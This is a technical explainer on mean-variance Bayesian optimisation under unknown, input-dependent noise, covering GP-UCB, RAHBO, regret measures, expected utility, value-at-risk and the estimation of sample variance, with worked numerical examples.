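# Mean-variance optimisation when the noise is unknown and depends on the choice

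## Choosing the best option from noisy trials

Mean-variance optimisation under unknown noise is the problem of using a limited number of costly trials to find an option whose results are high on average and vary little. It is a form of sequential decision-making, since each result informs the choice of the next trial. The average and variability of each option are unknown at the start and have to be estimated from the trials, and the variability may differ between options.

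*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial for laboratory scientists, describes a typical case. Chemists searching for a ruthenium-oxide catalyst choose two liquid volumes, a heating temperature and a heating time. Even a coarse grid of these settings has tens of thousands of combinations, and one stability test can take hundreds of hours. No formula connects the settings to the outcome, so the chemists have to make and test a combination to learn how well it works. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, says such problems usually allow a few hundred evaluations. The limit may come from time, money or the number of questions a volunteer is willing to answer.

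In symbols, an unknown function f gives the average result at each option x, and a trial at x returns

y = f(x) + noise,

where the noise averages zero and takes a fresh value at every trial. Almost all the work known to Frazier in 2018 gave the noise the same variance everywhere. The habit persists. According to *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), most studies in that field still start from constant noise, which is a sturdy baseline when data are few, although in real laboratories the scatter can shift with the process conditions. Statisticians call noise of this shifting kind heteroscedastic, or input-dependent. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, meet it when they tune computer programs that learn by trial and error: repeated training runs with identical settings end differently,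 and how differently depends on the settings.

### A score for average and spread

Someone who cares only about the average wants the largest f(x). For someone who also dislikes scatter, Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, adopt the mean-variance score

MV(x) = f(x) − αρ²(x).

Higher values of the objective are better. The user fixes the risk weight α ≥ 0 beforehand, and setting α = 0 reduces the problem to maximising the mean. The variance proxy ρ²(x) limits how heavy the tails of the noise can be by requiring that the expected value of e^(λ·noise) be at most e^(λ²ρ²(x)/2) for every number λ. The proxy is never smaller than the true variance. Gaussian noise with variance ρ²(x) meets the limit exactly, so for Gaussian noise the proxy can be read as the variance.

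Take three options with Gaussian noise. Option A has mean 10 and variance 9, option B has mean 9.5 and variance 1, and option C has mean 8 and variance 0.04. Their scores at four risk weights are:

| Risk weight α | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | A |
| 0.05 | 9.55 | 9.45 | 7.998 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 7.96 | B |
| 2 | −8 | 7.5 | 7.92 | C |

A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's and its variance is 8 higher, so A scores best while the risk weight α is below 0.5/8 = 0.0625. B's mean is 1.5 higher than C's and its variance is 0.96 higher, so B scores best from there until α reaches 1.5/0.96 = 1.5625. Above that, C scores best. The risk weight is the amount of average return the user will give up to remove one unit of variance.

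Che and colleagues point out that this rate depends on the units. If someone records the same results in units ten times smaller, every mean grows tenfold and every variance a hundredfold, and the two thresholds drop to 0.00625 and 0.15625. A user who kept α at 0.05 would then switch from A to B even though their preferences had not changed. Variance is also a contestable measure of risk because it penalises unexpectedly good results as heavily as unexpectedly bad ones.

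### Predicting untested options

One could test each of three options many times and compare the results, but with tens of thousands of options, or a temperature that can take any value in a range, each trial has to help predict the results at nearby points too. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a probability model over whole functions. Given the trials so far, it provides a predicted value, μ(x), for every point and a standard deviation, σ(x), that measures the prediction's uncertainty. As Frazier explains, under the model f(x) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction with 95% probability. Searching with this kind of model is called Bayesian optimisation.

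How much we can learn about one point from a trial at another depends on the kernel, a function that sets how strongly the values at the two points are correlated. Two growth temperatures a few degrees apart should give similar material, so the kernel makes their values highly correlated. A common kernel sets the correlation to exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the points and l is a length scale, usually fitted to the data. With a length scale of 10 degrees, the correlation is 0.88 for temperatures 5 degrees apart and 0.01 for temperatures 30 degrees apart.

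Suppose that before any trial the model puts f at 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. One trial then returns the value 2, with noise of variance 0.25. Working through the standard formulas gives:

| Distance from the trial | Prediction μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1.60 | 0.45 | 2.49 |
| 5 degrees | 1.41 | 0.61 | 2.64 |
| 8 degrees | 1.16 | 0.76 | 2.68 |
| 30 degrees | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.02 |

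Even at the tested temperature, the prediction is 1.6, lower than the reading of 2, because noise may explain part of a high reading. If the noise variance were 4, the prediction would be only 0.4. A Gaussian process therefore needs a value for the noise variance at each tested point to weight the readings, even when the user is indifferent to risk.

None of this would help if f could jump freely between the tested points. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyses two alternative assumptions that rule this out. The first is that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The second, which Makarova and colleagues adopt, is that f is a fixed function with a limited norm, a single number that grows as f becomes larger or more jagged than the kernel would lead one to expect. (The space of functions for which this norm is finite is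 the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS.) If the norm is at most B, then the values of f at two points with correlation r can differ by at most B√(2 − 2r). In the temperature example with B = 2, f can change by no more than about 0.2 over one degree and about 0.97 over five, so it cannot have a tall, narrow spike between two tested temperatures.

Such an assumption lets one derive upper and lower confidence bounds, μ(x) plus or minus a multiple of σ(x), between which f(x) lies with high probability. The multiple must be larger than 1.96 for the bounds to hold at every point and after every trial at once. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) gives it as B + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)), where δ is the tolerated chance of failure and γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the trials so far could have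 revealed about f. With B = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the multiple is about 5. Experimenters rarely use one that large. Makarova and colleagues set it to 2 in their tests, which is common practice because 2 performs better than the theoretical value.

### Where to try next

A trial can explore, by testing a point about which little is known, or exploit, by testing a point that already looks good. Srinivas and colleagues explain why neither is enough alone. Always testing where σ is largest teaches a great deal about the whole of f, but this includes regions where the maximum couldn't plausibly be, and the measured results don't affect where the search tests next. Always testing where μ is largest is too greedy and tends to settle on a minor peak. After the single trial in the table, the greedy rule would repeat the same temperature, and the purely exploratory rule would test the temperature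 farthest from it within the range.

Their method, GP-UCB (for Gaussian process upper confidence bound), tests the point with the highest upper bound on f. A bound can be high because the predicted value is high or because the prediction is uncertain, so the rule searches both promising and unfamiliar areas. In the temperature example with a multiple of 2, the bound peaks just under 8 degrees from the first trial, where the good result still raises the prediction but a new trial would add information. If the result there is poor, the bound falls and GP-UCB tests elsewhere. GP-UCB is one of several standard rules. Frazier names another, expected improvement, as the most commonly used. It tests the point with the largest expected gain over the best value found so far. Makarova and colleagues and Che and colleagues both use GP-UCB as the risk-neutral method for comparison, although Takeno and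 colleagues note that the known guarantees for its original form are weaker than the best achievable.

For a risk-averse user, GP-UCB has the plainer defect that it searches for the highest f(x), and the option with the highest mean may have a poor mean-variance score, as option A does at α = 1. It can even favour noisy options. Makarova and colleagues ran it on a test surface with three equally high peaks and different noise at each, and over 25 repetitions it sampled the noisiest peak most. This may be because its bound includes a bonus for uncertainty about f, which shrinks more slowly where there is more noise. Suppose the standard deviation of f starts at 1 at two separate points, and each is tested ten times. It falls to 0.69 if the noise variance is 9, and to 0.06 if the noise variance is 0.04. The noisier point keeps a large bonus for longer, so GP-UCB continues to sample it. RAHBO,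 the algorithm that Makarova and colleagues propose instead, adds a penalty for noise to the rule that chooses the next point.

### Ignorance and noise

Two quantities in this problem are called variance, and they enter the calculation with opposite signs. The first, σ²(x), describes uncertainty about f, and GP-UCB favours points where it is large. The second, the noise variance, describes how much the results at x scatter, and the score subtracts it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two examples. No amount of study will tell someone whether a coin will land heads or tails before it is tossed. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would resolve this. Uncertainty about the coin is called aleatoric, and uncertainty about the word is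 called epistemic.

Averaging 9 trials of option A gives its mean with a standard error of 1, and 900 trials reduce that to 0.1. The next single result still has a standard deviation of 3 and will fall between about 4 and 16 in 95% of cases. For option B, the corresponding range is roughly 7.5 to 11.5. More trials of A therefore improve the estimate of its mean but don't reduce the scatter a user will see in service. The mean-variance score penalises only this scatter, so it deducts nothing when little is known about an option.

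More trials reduce uncertainty only if they come from the right places. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a two-region example, in which unlimited data from the first region give no information about the second, although one observation there would remove the uncertainty. An experimenter who may test any option does not have this problem, but one who may not can be left with uncertainty that no permitted trial removes. For example, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, restrict their trials to settings that the model predicts to be safe.

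Using the score assumes that results will vary as much for the user as they did in the trials. In a materials laboratory, some of the variation comes from making the sample and some from measuring it. Only the first kind affects a customer who buys the material, but y contains both, so a score computed from y penalises a setting for variation from either source.

### Two ways of counting the loss

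Regret is the shortfall in score compared with the best option, x*. Makarova and colleagues use it in two forms. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every point tried over T rounds:

R_T = Σ [MV(x*) − MV(x_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Simple regret, MV(x*) − MV(x̂_T), measures the loss only at x̂_T, the point reported at the end. Someone running the search cannot observe simple or cumulative regret, because both depend on the unknown f and ρ². Researchers use them to judge methods, in theory or on test problems with known answers. A good method's cumulative regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

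At α = 1, B is the best of the three options, with a score of 8.5. Each trial of A adds 7.5 to the cumulative regret, and each trial of C adds 0.54. Someone who tries A three times, B five times and C twice has a cumulative regret of 23.58, but their simple regret is zero if they then report B. Someone who tries C ten times and reports C has a cumulative regret of only 5.4, but a simple regret of 0.54.

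Which of the two people did better depends on what the trials were for. SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, needs frequent retuning to keep its pulses strong, and Makarova and colleagues note that operators do this while visiting scientists are running experiments. Every weak or erratic setting spoils somebody's measurements, so the operator cares about cumulative regret. When a round consists of several repeats, Che and colleagues multiply the shortfall by the number of repeats, which is closer to the operator's actual loss. An engineer who tests settings offline and then keeps one permanently cares about simple regret, because testing a bad setting does no more harm than testing a good one.

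Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, make the same distinction between a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where the test subjects are also the patients, and a trial of face creams, where only the product that reaches the shops matters. They also prove that, for a finite list of options judged by their means, the two aims conflict in the long run. The smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its simple regret must sometimes be, because it tries options that look inferior too few times. With a small or moderate number of trials, methods designed for low cumulative regret may also give the better final answer.

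## What the variance penalty rewards and when it misleads

The practice of trading off an average against a variance comes from finance. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) considered how an investor should divide money among securities. He rejected the rule of maximising expected return because an investor who follows it puts everything into the security with the highest expected return. Investors do diversify, and Markowitz thought this sensible. He proposed that they treat expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable.

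Markowitz's rule has no risk weight. It discards a portfolio if another has a higher expected return with no more variance, or less variance with no lower expected return. He called the remaining portfolios efficient and left the investor to choose among them. Options A, B and C from the earlier example are all efficient, because those with lower means also have lower variances.

The mean-variance score fixes in advance how much mean to give up for a reduction in variance. This produces a single winner, but it can exclude efficient options altogether. An option with mean 8.7 and variance 0.6 is efficient alongside A, B and C, but it outscores C only when α is below 1.25 and B only when α is above 2, so no risk weight makes it the best. Someone who wanted the highest mean among options with a variance below 0.7 would choose it. Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion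 in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, study this kind of cap as one alternative to the weighted score.

Markowitz also split the investor's task into two stages: forming beliefs about future performance from observation and experience, then making a choice based on those beliefs. His paper deals with the second stage and takes the means and variances as given. An experimenter who faces unknown noise has to carry out both stages, and every observation uses resources.

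### The justification from expected utility

Johnstone and Lindley (2013) note in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* that expected utility theory is the model of rational choice in most of economics and statistics. A person attaches a utility to every possible result and picks the option with the highest average utility. The standard argument for the mean-variance score assumes that the utility of a result y is −e^(−ay), where a larger a means more aversion to risk, and that results are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ².

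For a Gaussian y, the average of e^(ty) is e^(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t = −a gives

E[−e^(−ay)] = −e^(−aμ + a²σ²/2) = −e^(−a(μ − aσ²/2)).

The last expression is the utility of receiving μ − aσ²/2 for certain. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent because the person values it as much as the uncertain result. The option with the highest expected utility is therefore the one with the highest μ − aσ²/2, which is the mean-variance score with α = a/2.

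A weaker result holds without Gaussian noise. The variance proxy ρ²(x) bounds the average of e^(λ·noise) for every λ, including λ = −a. The same steps therefore show that, for a person with exponential utility, the certainty equivalent is at least f(x) − aρ²(x)/2, which is the score with the proxy in place of the variance.

The certainty equivalent also shows how strong a given risk weight is. Option A has mean 10 and variance 9, so at α = 1 it scores 1. A user with that weight would trade a result from A for a sure 1, although A returns more than 1 in 99.9% of trials. Few people would accept that trade. Someone who would trade A for a sure 9, but for nothing less, has a risk weight of (10 − 9)/9, or about 0.11, which is already enough to make B the best of the three options.

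### One preference in several notations

Papers write the same preference in different ways. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) minimises σ² − ρμ, where ρ is a risk tolerance unrelated to the variance proxy. Dividing by −ρ turns this into maximising μ − σ²/ρ. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (Dai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) maximises ωf − (1 − ω)σ², with a weight ω between 0 and 1. Dividing by ω turns this into maximising f − ((1 − ω)/ω)σ².

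| Source | Score | Aim | Risk weight α | Setting equivalent to α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makarova and colleagues | f − αρ² | maximise | α | α = 4 |
| Sani and colleagues | σ² − ρμ | minimise | 1/ρ | ρ = 0.25 |
| Dai and colleagues | ωf − (1 − ω)σ² | maximise | (1 − ω)/ω | ω = 0.2 |
| Exponential utility, Gaussian results | −e^(−ay), averaged | maximise | a/2 | a = 8 |

The names vary more than the formulas. Makarova and colleagues call α the "coefficient of absolute risk tolerance", although a larger α means less tolerance. Sani and colleagues had given that name to the reciprocal of α. Che and colleagues use the same α as Makarova and colleagues but describe it as risk aversion.

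Dai and colleagues' score is ω times MV(x), so converting between the two preserves the ranking of options but changes the size of the differences. At ω = 0.2, a shortfall of 0.1 in their score is a shortfall of 0.5 in MV(x).

### Why α has no meaning without units

Suppose a laboratory switches to smaller units and every recorded result grows by a factor c. The mean becomes cf and the variance c²ρ². With a new risk weight α′, the score is

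cf − α′c²ρ² = c(f − α′cρ²).

This gives the old ranking if α′c = α, so the user has to divide the risk weight by c. Both thresholds in the three-option example therefore fell tenfold when c was 10. A user who chose B at α = 1 would have to set α′ = 0.1 in the new units to still get B.

The risk weight α depends on the units of the objective, so a value that looks extreme may be ordinary. Makarova and colleagues use values from 0.5 to 5 on their simulation of the SwissFEL laser, and 20 and 100 when tuning a program that detects credit-card fraud. They score the program by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on fraudulent and legitimate transactions, which lies between 0 and 1. At α = 100, a standard deviation of 0.01 carries a penalty of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, the same as losing 0.01 in mean balanced accuracy. In percentage points, the same preference is α = 1, so the penalty is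 one point for a standard deviation of one point and four points for a standard deviation of two.

The weight ω looks like a percentage of concern for the mean, but it also depends on the units of measurement. An ω of 0.3 corresponds to a risk weight of 2.33. In units ten times smaller, the same preference has a risk weight of 0.233 and an ω of 0.81. Dai and colleagues set ω to 0.3 (a risk weight of 2.33) on an artificial test function, 0.975 (0.026) when growing plants for leaf area and 0.2 (4) when tuning a classifier of handwritten characters. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the plant growers mind variation less.

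The user has to choose α before the search. One way is to take an option with a familiar mean and variance and ask what sure result would be just as good, as with A and the sure 9. Another is to put results on a standard scale first. Che and colleagues set α = 1 only after doing this, and warn that it is harder to do during a search. If the scale changes as results come in, a constant α represents a different preference after each change.

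A third way, closer to what Markowitz had in mind, is to use the mean and variance estimates from a finished search to recompute the best option for several values of α, then compare the estimated mean and variance of each. The estimates will be poorest for options that looked bad under the α used in the search, so switching to a very different α would need new trials.

Replacing the variance with the standard deviation removes the problem of units, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor when the units change. Zimin and colleagues analyse such a score for a finite list of options and obtain a weaker guarantee than for the mean-variance score. Halving the gap between an option and the best one doubles their bound on the loss from trying that option under the mean-variance score, but multiplies it by eight when the score uses the standard deviation. The square root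 is steep near zero, so a small error in a small variance becomes a large error in the standard deviation.

### A gamble that cannot lose

With α = 0.2, a sure 0 scores higher than a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, even though the gamble never pays less. The gamble has mean 1 and variance 9, so it scores 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8, while the sure 0 scores 0.

Sani and colleagues include this failure among the standard criticisms of mean-variance and attribute it to the mean and variance being of different orders. Doubling the prize doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. At these odds, the score rises until the prize reaches about 2.8, then falls, and is negative for any prize above about 5.6. A smaller risk weight only moves these points to larger prizes. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation doesn't help either, since the gamble has a standard deviation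 of 3 and loses to the certain payoff of 0 as soon as the weight exceeds one third.

This contradiction cannot arise when the results are Gaussian. One Gaussian option is at least as good as another at every percentile only if their variances are equal and its mean is no lower, in which case its score is also no lower. But RAHBO's assumptions also allow some non-Gaussian noise. They require the variance to equal the variance proxy, which is true of a fair coin that pays 0 or 20. At α = 0.2, the coin scores 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.

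Someone with exponential utility would accept either gamble. A risk weight of 0.2 corresponds to a = 0.4, and the certainty equivalent of the one-in-ten gamble is then 0.26, which is more than the zero from declining. The score goes wrong because it reduces the distribution to a mean and a variance. With a risk weight of 0.02, the score is 0.82 and the certainty equivalent is 0.84, so the lost detail hardly matters.

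Sani and colleagues write that expected utility theory justifies the mean-variance model only for Gaussian outcomes. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, calls the similar claim that it needs either Gaussian returns or a quadratic utility a common mistake. He argues that either condition is sufficient but neither is necessary, and that the model is adequate if a careful choice from the efficient combinations comes close to maximising expected utility for a wide variety of risk-averse people. The gamble supports his view at α = 0.02 but not at α = 0.2. Its standard deviation is 3, while the user's risk tolerance, 1/α, is 50 in the first case and 5 in the second. Mean-variance is a good approximation when the spread of results is small relative to the risk tolerance. Otherwise it can be a bad one, especially if a long shot supplies most of the variance. Markowitz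 had already recommended the rule in 1952 for "investment" more than for "speculative" behaviour.

### Equal variances, unequal dangers

Variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally. A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has mean 1 and variance 9, and so does its mirror image, which pays 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 8 with probability 0.1. The two therefore score the same at every risk weight, although the difference would matter a great deal to someone who could not survive a loss of 8.

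The problem is clearer with rare disasters. Option B has Gaussian results with mean 9.5 and variance 1, and practically never returns less than 5. Option D returns about 9.53 in 999 trials out of 1,000 and about −22.1 in the remaining one. Its mean is also 9.5, and its variance is also 1 because a large deviation adds little to the variance if it is rare enough. B and D therefore have the same score for every α.

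In an actual search, D would probably look better than B. There is a 90% chance that 100 trials of D include no disaster. All the results would then be identical and the estimated variance would be zero, giving D an estimated score of 9.53, compared with its true score of 8.5 at α = 1.

By contrast, the smallest valid variance proxy for option D is about 72, which would lower the score at α = 1 to roughly −63. RAHBO cannot use this because it learns from the sample variance and assumes that the proxy equals the variance. Its guarantees therefore do not cover D, but an experimenter who has seen 100 identical results cannot tell that the assumption fails.

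### Scoring the worst results

Two other measures describe the bad end of the distribution directly. The value-at-risk at level p is the p-percentile of the results, so at the 1% level, one result in a hundred is that low or lower. The conditional value-at-risk at that level is the average of the worst 1% of results. In both definitions, results are gains, so higher values are better.

| Option | Mean | Variance | MV at α = 1 | 1% value-at-risk | 1% conditional value-at-risk |
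|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3.02 | 2.00 |
| B | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 7.17 | 6.83 |
| C | 8 | 0.04 | 7.96 | 7.53 | 7.47 |
| D | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 9.53 | 6.37 |

Both measures fix the failure of dominance. If one option never pays less than another, neither its percentiles nor its average over the worst results can be lower. At the 1% level, the one-in-ten gamble ties with the sure 0 on both measures. Neither measure penalises or rewards good surprises.

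Value-at-risk still excludes the disaster, which lies beyond the 1% cut-off, so it ranks D first and would do so even if the rare result were −1,000. Conditional value-at-risk includes the disaster in its average and ranks D below B. It is also a coherent measure of risk, the term in financial mathematics for a measure that satisfies a list of axioms, including respect for dominance. According to Sani and colleagues, variance and value-at-risk both violate those axioms.

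The user still has to choose the level carefully. At 5%, the average for D combines one disaster with 49 good results in every thousand and comes to 8.90, well above B's 7.44. A user who fears an event that rare needs a level closer to its frequency.

Estimating such a level takes many trials. A hundred trials of one option contain on average one result from the worst 1%, and 37% of the time they contain none. Collecting ten such results takes about a thousand trials, more than a typical search runs in total. An experimenter can get by with fewer trials by assuming a shape for the distribution, but if that shape is Gaussian, both measures become the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation and give no extra information about disasters.

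Nguyen, Dai and colleagues, in *Optimizing Conditional Value-At-Risk of Black-Box Functions* (2021), deal with the shortage by modelling the cause of the variation. In their example, a farmer chooses an amount of fertiliser, but the yield also depends on the weather, which the farmer cannot control. An experimenter can set the weather in a laboratory or a simulation and knows how often each kind occurs. A Gaussian process predicts the yield for every combination of fertiliser amount and weather, so a trial in one kind of weather also informs the predictions for others.

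Their algorithm CV-UCB starts from upper and lower confidence bounds on the yield in each kind of weather. For a given amount of fertiliser, the 1% value-at-risk of the upper bounds is an upper bound on the true value-at-risk, and likewise for the lower bounds. Conditional value-at-risk at level p is the average value-at-risk over all levels from 0 to p, so averaging the bounds over those levels bounds it. CV-UCB tests the amount of fertiliser with the highest upper bound. To choose the weather for the trial, it finds the level at which the value-at-risk is most uncertain and picks a kind of weather whose uncertain yield contributes to that uncertainty. A second algorithm, CV-TS, draws one random function from the Gaussian process and tests the amount with the best conditional value-at-risk under that function.

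Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with finitely many options and kinds of weather, the average shortfall in conditional value-at-risk shrinks towards zero under both algorithms. An earlier method they review does the same for value-at-risk.

These guarantees depend on knowing what causes the variation. Dai and colleagues object that in practice the environmental variable often has no explicit definition or is beyond anyone's control, and they count their own plant experiments among such cases. A chemist who repeats a catalyst test and gets a different answer sees that the results vary but not why. One method that Nguyen and colleagues review optimises both measures without observing the environmental variable or knowing its distribution, but it relies on an approximate model and has no performance guarantee.

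### The case for keeping variance

Variance is much easier to estimate from data. Two repeats at a point are enough for an unbiased estimate, every result contributes to it, and nobody has to identify the source of the variation. Makarova and colleagues can therefore treat each sample variance as a noisy observation of an unknown function and model that function with a second Gaussian process, much as they model the mean. This convenience is useful only if variance measures what the user cares about. Markowitz (1976) conceded in *Markowitz Revisited* that an inadequate mean-variance analysis "merely gives us the wrong answer at low cost".

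The variance penalty also ranks options the same way however many times someone uses them. As Sani and colleagues point out, the variance of a sum of n independent results is n times the variance of one, so the score of the total is n times the score of a single result. Under value-at-risk, the ranking can change with the number of uses. At the 1% level, C beats B for a single use, but for the total of ten uses B scores 87.6 and C scores 78.5, because independent good and bad results partly cancel.

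Variance penalises unusually good results as much as bad ones, which is a defect for an investor but may suit an experimenter who wants repeatable results. Dai and colleagues report that plant biologists often prefer growing conditions with low noise variance because these are easier to replicate. In their test, they vary acidity and ammonium concentration to increase leaf area. A biologist who publishes a growing recipe wants other laboratories to obtain the published leaf area, and an unusually good first harvest misleads them as much as a bad one. Che and colleagues describe the same difficulty in tuning programs that learn by trial and error, where the configuration that looked best in the search can fail to reproduce its performance in later runs.

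## Learning a variance that changes with the input

Two repeats at a point give only a very rough estimate of the variance, and repeating every point hundreds of times is impractical. RAHBO therefore pools the rough estimates from different points.

### Two readings from one set of repeats

In each round the experimenter evaluates one point x a fixed number of times, k, and gets the results y₁, …, y_k. Makarova and colleagues reduce these to a sample mean m and a sample variance s²:

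m = (1/k) Σ yᵢ

s² = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (yᵢ − m)²

Suppose five trials of option B return 9.1, 10.4, 8.6, 9.9 and 9.7. The sample mean is 9.54 and the sample variance s² is 0.49, while the true mean and variance are 9.5 and 1. About a quarter of such sets have a sample variance this low. Dividing by k − 1 instead of k makes s² correct on average. The results lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so dividing by k would underestimate the variance on average.

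The sample mean of k evaluations at x equals the unknown f(x) plus an error with variance ρ²(x)/k. The sample variance equals the unknown ρ²(x) plus an error η(x) with mean zero. RAHBO fits one Gaussian process to the sample means and another to the sample variances.

The sample variance of repeated evaluations at the same x equals half the average squared difference between pairs of results. Both results in a pair contain the same f(x), which cancels in the subtraction, so repeats give information about the noise even when f is unknown.

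### How a noisy point loses weight

Let m now stand for the list of sample means at the t points tested so far. The Gaussian process for f then gives

μ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹m

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹κ(x)

Here κ(x, x) is the prior variance at x, K is the matrix of kernel values between tested points, and κ(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tested point. Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the noise variances of the readings, ρ²(xᵢ)/k. In a model with constant noise, these entries are all equal.

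The prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of the readings, and Σ helps to set the weights. Take two tested temperatures 10 degrees apart, a length scale of 10 degrees and a prior standard deviation of 1. The prediction halfway between them uses these weights:

| Noise variances of the two readings | Weights | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.54 and 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 and 4 | 0.80 and 0.08 | 0.47 |
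| 0.04 and 4, both treated as 2.02 | 0.24 and 0.24 | 0.76 |

In the second row, the prediction depends almost entirely on the accurate reading. A model that assumes the average noise at both points gives the two readings equal weight, and so loses most of the benefit of the accurate one.

If the noise is Gaussian, averaging the repeats first loses no information. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) points out that repeats at one point are equivalent to a single Gaussian observation of their mean, with the variance divided by the number of repeats. Averaging also saves computing time, because fifty settings with ten repeats each need a 50 × 50 matrix instead of a 500 × 500 one. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, obtain the same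 saving without any approximation when they fit the noise and the kernel.

### The noise in a sample variance

With two repeats, the sample variance is s² = (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If the noise is Gaussian, the difference y₁ − y₂ has variance 2ρ², so s² is ρ² times the square of a standard Gaussian variable. That square has variance 2, so s² has variance 2ρ⁴. Its standard deviation is therefore about 1.41 times ρ², the noise variance it estimates.

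For general k, Makarova and colleagues start from the formula

Var(s²) = μ₄/k − (k − 3)ρ⁴/(k(k − 1)),

where μ₄ is the average fourth power of the noise. Gaussian noise has μ₄ = 3ρ⁴, and therefore

Var(s²) = [3(k − 1) − (k − 3)]ρ⁴/(k(k − 1)) = 2ρ⁴/(k − 1).

With ρ = 1, the standard deviations of the two readings are:

| Repeats k | Sample mean | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
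| 5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Reducing the standard deviation of s² to 10% of the true variance takes 201 repeats. Che and colleagues built a data set with 50 training runs per configuration because existing collections, with at most ten, could be too small to estimate the variance reliably. By this formula, going from ten runs to 50 reduces the standard deviation of s² from 47% to 20% of the true variance.

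The error is also largest where the penalty is largest. After ten trials of option A, whose variance is 9, the estimated mean has a standard deviation of 0.95 and the estimated variance has a standard deviation of 4.24. At α = 1, most of the error in A's estimated score therefore comes from the penalty. For option C, whose variance is 0.04, the standard deviations are 0.06 for the mean and 0.02 for the variance, so most of the error comes from the mean.

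Pooling trials from neighbouring points reduces the number needed at each point to estimate the variance. If ten neighbours have nearly the same variance, two trials at each give a pooled estimate with a standard deviation of 0.45ρ², which is as precise as eleven trials at a single point. The twenty trials also measure the mean at all ten points.

All these figures depend on μ₄. Option D, with its one-in-a-thousand disaster, has the same variance as B, but at k = 10 its sample variance has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 0.47 for B. Nearly every set of ten samples gives an s² of zero, and the rare set that includes a disaster gives about 100.

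### Which model comes first

Fitting the Gaussian process for the mean requires the noise variance ρ²(xᵢ)/k at each tested point, but ρ² is unknown. Using the sample variance s² in its place would be risky because, with two repeats, there is a 25% chance that s² is less than a tenth of ρ², and then a poor reading would be modelled as more than ten times as precise as it is.

RAHBO avoids the circularity by updating the variance model first, from the sample variances alone. That model gives an upper confidence bound on the variance, ucb(xᵢ), at every tested point. The entries of Σ in the model for the mean are then

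min{ucb(xᵢ), ϱ̄²}/k,

where ϱ̄² is an upper limit on the noise variance that the user supplies beforehand. Overstating the noise widens the confidence bounds on f but keeps them valid, whereas understating it makes them too narrow. The variance model changes in every round, so an old reading can gain weight without any further trials at its point.

The same circularity arises again, because the noise in s² has variance 2ρ⁴/(k − 1), which depends on the unknown variance ρ². For their theory, Makarova and colleagues replace this with 2ϱ̄⁴/(k − 1), which they call "rather conservative". The replacement overstates the noise most at the low-variance points a risk-averse user is looking for. Suppose the upper limit ϱ̄² is 9 and ten trials of option C return a sample variance of 0.04, equal to the true variance. The true standard deviation of that sample variance is 0.019, but the model uses 4.24.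 If the prior standard deviation for the variance is 3, the predicted variance is 0.01 ± 4.9 (two standard deviations).

RAHBO would then enter 0.49 as the noise of C's sample mean instead of the correct 0.004. If the prior standard deviation of f is 1, the weight on that sample mean falls from nearly 1 to 0.67. Makarova et al. and Che et al. use a single noise level for all the sample variances in their experiments, which is simpler but does not account for the large differences between A and C.

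### Where the assumptions fail

RAHBO's guarantees require ρ² to vary smoothly with x, in the same sense as f, though with its own kernel. This can fail. For example, measurements of a material that changes phase at some temperature may vary little below that temperature and a great deal just above it. A smooth model would blur the jump and understate the noise just above the transition. The realistic tests are little help in assessing this risk because the variance in both is smooth by construction. Makarova and colleagues simulate the SwissFEL noise with a Gaussian process fitted to squared residuals, and Dai and colleagues also generate their plant data from fitted Gaussian processes.

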